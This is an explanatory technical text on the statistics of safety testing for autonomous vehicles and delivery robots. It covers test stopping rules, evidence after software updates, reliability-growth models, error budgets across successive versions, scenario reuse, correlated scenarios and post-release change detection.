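An October 2026 update added a stopping rule to this test. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, testers add cases until a calculated confidence level passes a target. The calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and passing an easier case counts as evidence for a wider range of conditions. In the worked example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the resulting confidence depends on assuming that there are no failures between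 the tested cases.

The project's own results give reasons to doubt this. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 73% of high-risk runs, 89% of medium-risk runs and 78% of low-risk runs, so it was no safer in the easier cases than in the high-risk ones. In the test with a right-turning vehicle, it crashed in one of three runs of one case and two of three runs of another.

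The update repeats the crash rate from 2025, and Autoware again passed six of the 14 skills, but not the same six. In 2025, it failed 14 of 46 cases in which a vehicle cut in, while in 2026 it passed all 36. When merging into a roundabout, it passed all 40 cases in 2025 but crashed in eight of 120 runs in 2026.

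## Does the evidence survive an update or a changed environment?

Developers usually keep changing a robot while testers are measuring it. When they find a failure, they retrain the policy and test again. Retraining can change how the policy acts in any scenario, including ones it used to handle well, so each version is in effect a new robot with its own failure probability.

Suppose the delivery robot fails on 8% of all trips, 3% at wet kerbs and 5% elsewhere. Its developers retrain it on wet kerbs, and failures there fall to 1% of all trips. But the new policy has also learned to hesitate at anything shiny, and failures elsewhere rise to 7.5%. The overall failure rate is now 8.5%, but repeating only the wet-kerb tests would show an improvement.

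After an update, the team can throw away the old results, argue that they still apply, or fit a trend to the whole record. Throwing them away is the safest choice, but a team that updates its software every week may never finish a 300-trip test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends retesting the parts that a change affects. That works for hand-written code, but a retrained network has few separate parts.

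For a small patch, the team can sometimes put an upper limit on the increase in the failure rate by replaying recordings of 299 randomly chosen trips through the new version. If the new version gives the same commands throughout, the team can be 95% confident that the patch affects fewer than 1% of trips, and so has added less than 1 percentage point to the failure rate. This check is much less useful after retraining, which usually changes the commands slightly on nearly every trip.

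### Arguing that the new version is no worse

In the 2020 extension of their conservative Bayesian method, Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an old version's record is worth. In the earlier example, the engineers' strong initial confidence in a car meant that 69 million miles without a death were enough to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose the company then updates the software. The further driving required depends on how sure the engineers are that the new version is no worse:

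| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the engineers have made a weaker claim about the new version. In the worst case that fits their beliefs, there is a 20% chance that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver. Miles driven by the old version can't rule that out. By the paper's formula, the new version always needs at least about 160 million miles, however far the old version has driven. An extremely long clean record for the old version eventually raises the requirement, because such a record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect.

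The same calculation applies if the software stays the same but the car moves to a new city. In both cases, the most useful evidence for the company compares the two situations directly, for example by running both versions in the same scenarios.

### Fitting a trend to the failures

Reliability-growth models assume that repairs gradually reduce the failure rate. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each failure and its repair lower the rate by roughly the same proportion. If the rate starts at *a* per trip and each repair lowers it by a fraction *b*, then after *t* trips:

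failure rate = a / (1 + abt)

expected failures so far = ln(1 + abt) / b

If a delivery robot starts with a 20% failure rate and each repair cuts that rate by 5% of its current value, the rate would reach 10% after 100 trips and about 14 failures. Reaching 5% would take 300 trips and about 28 failures.

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, fitted this curve and two others to disengagements by four companies' self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They used days instead of trips and multiplied each day's rate by the distance each car drove. The rates for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI fell over the two years, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles.

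None of the three curves fitted Pony AI's record well. All its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, so its estimated disengagement rate started at about 10 per 1,000 miles and its later improvement looked very large.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same data by month and found that Waymo's improvement could be due to chance. Its disengagement rate fell by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent. With this extra variation included, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%. The declines of 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI were still statistically significant.

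The choice of curve also affects the forecast. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues applied growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, they predicted the median distance to the next one. The models disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model for its own past errors brought most of them into rough agreement, at 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

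Even if a model has forecast well so far, its predictions won't reflect a harmful update until new failures occur. If an update raises a robot's collision rate from one in 100,000 trips to one in 10,000, the model will keep predicting the old trend for 10,000 trips on average. This is another reason not to base a safety claim on the trend in disengagements.

### Testing one candidate after another

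A team that discards its old results can still mislead itself. Suppose it tests each new version at the 5% level and releases the first one that passes. If ten versions in a row all fail on 10% of trips, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The calculation is the same as for restarting a test of an unchanged robot, even though the team has tried to improve each version. To keep the overall chance of releasing a bad version at 5%, the team has to divide that 5% among the versions it tests.

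If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the shares must shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare two ways of dividing an error budget over an endless series of tests. One halves the share each time, starting at 2.5%. The other gives the *k*th test a share of:

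(6/π²) × 5% / k²

The table shows how many trips without a failure each version of the delivery robot would then need to pass:

| Version | Share, halving | Clean trips | Share, inverse square | Clean trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 36 | 3.0% | 34 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 42 | 0.76% | 47 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 62 | 0.12% | 64 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 95 | 0.03% | 77 |
| 20 | 0.000005% | 161 | 0.008% | 91 |

The inverse-square rule is better for a long series. In a betting test, the tenth version would need a capital of about 3,300.

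When a version passes, the team can reuse its share of the 5% budget for later versions, as AnyRank does with decided comparisons. A team could therefore give the first version the whole 5% and keep testing at that level until a version fails. Nothing would then be left for the next version, so a cautious team holds some of the budget back.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can let small declines add up. Suppose the team accepts any update that adds no more than 1 percentage point to the failure rate. A robot that starts at 5% could reach the operator's 10% limit after five updates that each satisfy the rule. Drug regulators call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software and found that it occurred regularly under simple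 approval rules with a fixed error rate. Rules that limited errors across the whole series of updates controlled it while still approving most of the useful ones.

For the robot, the simplest protection is to test every version against the original 10% limit. But a change in the environment can still invalidate the test results. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such error budgets for a series of updates are valid only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

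### Reusing the same scenarios

These calculations assume that each version faces new, randomly drawn trips. Teams often prefer to reuse a fixed set of scenarios because collecting new ones is expensive. Suppose a robot that fails on 10% of trips also fails in 10 of 100 test scenarios. If its developers see which ten it failed and train it to handle only those, it will pass all 100 scenarios but still fail on nearly 10% of trips in the town.

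The less developers learn from a test, the less precisely they can tune a robot to it. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) propose telling developers only whether each version passed. The first test has two possible results, so the developers' next version can be one of at most two. After two tests there are four possible histories, and so on. Over ten tests, the versions they might submit form a tree of at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023.

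In principle, the developers could have written down that whole tree before the first test, so dividing the 5% by 1,023 limits the chance of approving any bad version, even though the developers react to the results. The delivery robot would need 95 scenarios without a failure, and all ten versions could use the same 95. Feng and colleagues also show how to gain statistical power by recycling the shares of the 5% assigned to approved versions and using the similarity between successive versions.

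Reusing test cases saves less for robots than for medical software, which can reread stored scans at almost no cost. Testing ten versions on the same 95 scenarios takes 950 runs. With fresh scenarios, each version could have a 0.5% share, which requires 51 clean runs per version, or 510 in total. Reuse is therefore worthwhile only if finding or building a scenario costs more than running it.

Rerunning previously failed tests after every update is a good way to check that a repair has lasted, but not to estimate the system's failure rate in the town.

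### A thousand scenarios or fifty trips?

One trip can contain many scenarios, such as crossings, kerbs and encounters with dogs. Suppose testers score 20 scenarios on each of 50 trips. Scenarios on the same trip share the weather, the battery and any dirt on the camera, so their results tend to be alike. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent scenarios is:

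1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 208

The margin of error is about 2.2 times as wide as it would be for 1,000 independent scenarios. Scoring more scenarios per trip hardly helps, because the effective number from 50 trips cannot exceed 50/0.2, or 250.

Correlation between scenarios from the same trip can also invalidate an error guarantee. A robot that fails in 10% of scenarios has a 4.7% chance of completing 29 in a row if the scenarios are independent. Under a standard model in which trips vary in difficulty, the chance is about 27% if the first 20 scenarios come from one trip and the other nine from the next.

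A betting test that treats each scenario as a separate bet also loses its guarantee, because a bad robot's chance of failing in the next scenario can drop below 10%. In that model, after ten successes on one trip, that chance is about 3%, because the trip is probably easy.

The testers can solve this by betting once per trip and scoring each trip by the share of its scenarios that failed. If they draw trips at random, a bad robot's average score is at least 0.10, however strongly the results within a trip are correlated. Even a perfect robot then needs at least 29 trips to pass. Zhao and colleagues likewise allow assessors to use a trip as the unit if they can justify treating trips as independent and alike. If a week of rain affects many trips, the unit may have to be a week.

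Larger units don't help if the failure rate itself drifts:

| Method | Correlated scenarios within a trip | Drifting failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample test, SPRT or batch design | Valid with one pass-or-fail result per trip | The usual guarantee fails |
| Betting test against 10% | Valid with one score per trip | Valid only if a bad robot's rate never drops below 10% |
| Confidence sequence for the average so far | Valid with one score per trip | Valid, but only for the past average |

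For example, a robot that fails on 5% of trips in the dry half of the year and 15% in the wet half would usually pass a betting test that began in dry weather, although its average failure rate for the year is 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use the kind of confidence sequence in the last row for drifting data. In their simulations, this sacrificed little precision, since the betting bounds were generally tighter only in small samples.

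### Watching for trouble after release

After release, the team can run a second sequential test whose null hypothesis is that the robot is still good enough. This test can err by raising a false alarm, which takes a good robot off the street, or by raising an alarm too late, which leaves a bad robot in service longer.

Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper confidence limit for the failure rate before release and a running lower limit for the average rate since release. Their method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If each limit has 97.5% confidence, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

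The method ignores changes that do no harm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas took a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on images they had blurred, shifted or covered with zigzag lines. Only shifting the images consistently did serious harm, although it was arguably the mildest change to a human eye.

Averaging over the whole period since release delays the alarm if the robot has a long good record. Suppose it fails on 5% of its first 1,000 trips and then on 20%. Its average doesn't pass 10% for another 500 trips, so even a monitor using the true rates would take that long to raise an alarm set at 10%.

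Change-point detection avoids this by looking for a recent deterioration. One method starts a new test at every trip and sounds the alarm when any of these tests does. If each test has a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 1/δ trips. The delay is roughly the logarithm of 1/δ divided by the average evidence gained per trip. For a robot that used to fail on 5% of trips, likelihood-ratio tests designed for each change give:

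| Average trips before a false alarm, at least | Delay if the rate rises to 20% | Delay if it rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 trips | 220 trips |
| 1,000 | 49 | 330 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 450 |

Making the guarantee against false alarms ten times stronger adds only about 16 trips to the delay for the larger change and 110 for the smaller one. The size of the change affects the delay much more. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, likewise show that the expected delay falls as the harm grows. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend change detection to partial scores and other bounded results that have no simple probability formula.

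Some teams may want to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, for instance if an alarm triggers an expensive recall. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often means a longer delay in detecting a real change. The team could give the test that starts at trip *k* a share of a 5% budget proportional to 1/*k*², the same share as the *k*th software version gets. If the failure rate rose to 20% after 10,000 trips, the alarm would come about 157 trips later.

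These delays are short for a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day, but collisions are too rare for a change in their rate to be detected so quickly. If the rate doubled from one to two per 100,000 trips, the fleet would have a collision every 50 days on average instead of every 100, and a reliable alarm could take many months.

Monitoring also requires knowing whether each trip succeeded, and customers may report a missing parcel late or not at all. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few verified results with many automatic assessments. A delivery company could use an image model to assess a doorstep photograph from every trip while staff check one in 20. The monitor would correct the model's average assessment by its average error on the checked trips, as in the paired simulation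 runs. The limit on false alarms holds even if the image model is poor, but the alarm comes sooner only if the model is good.
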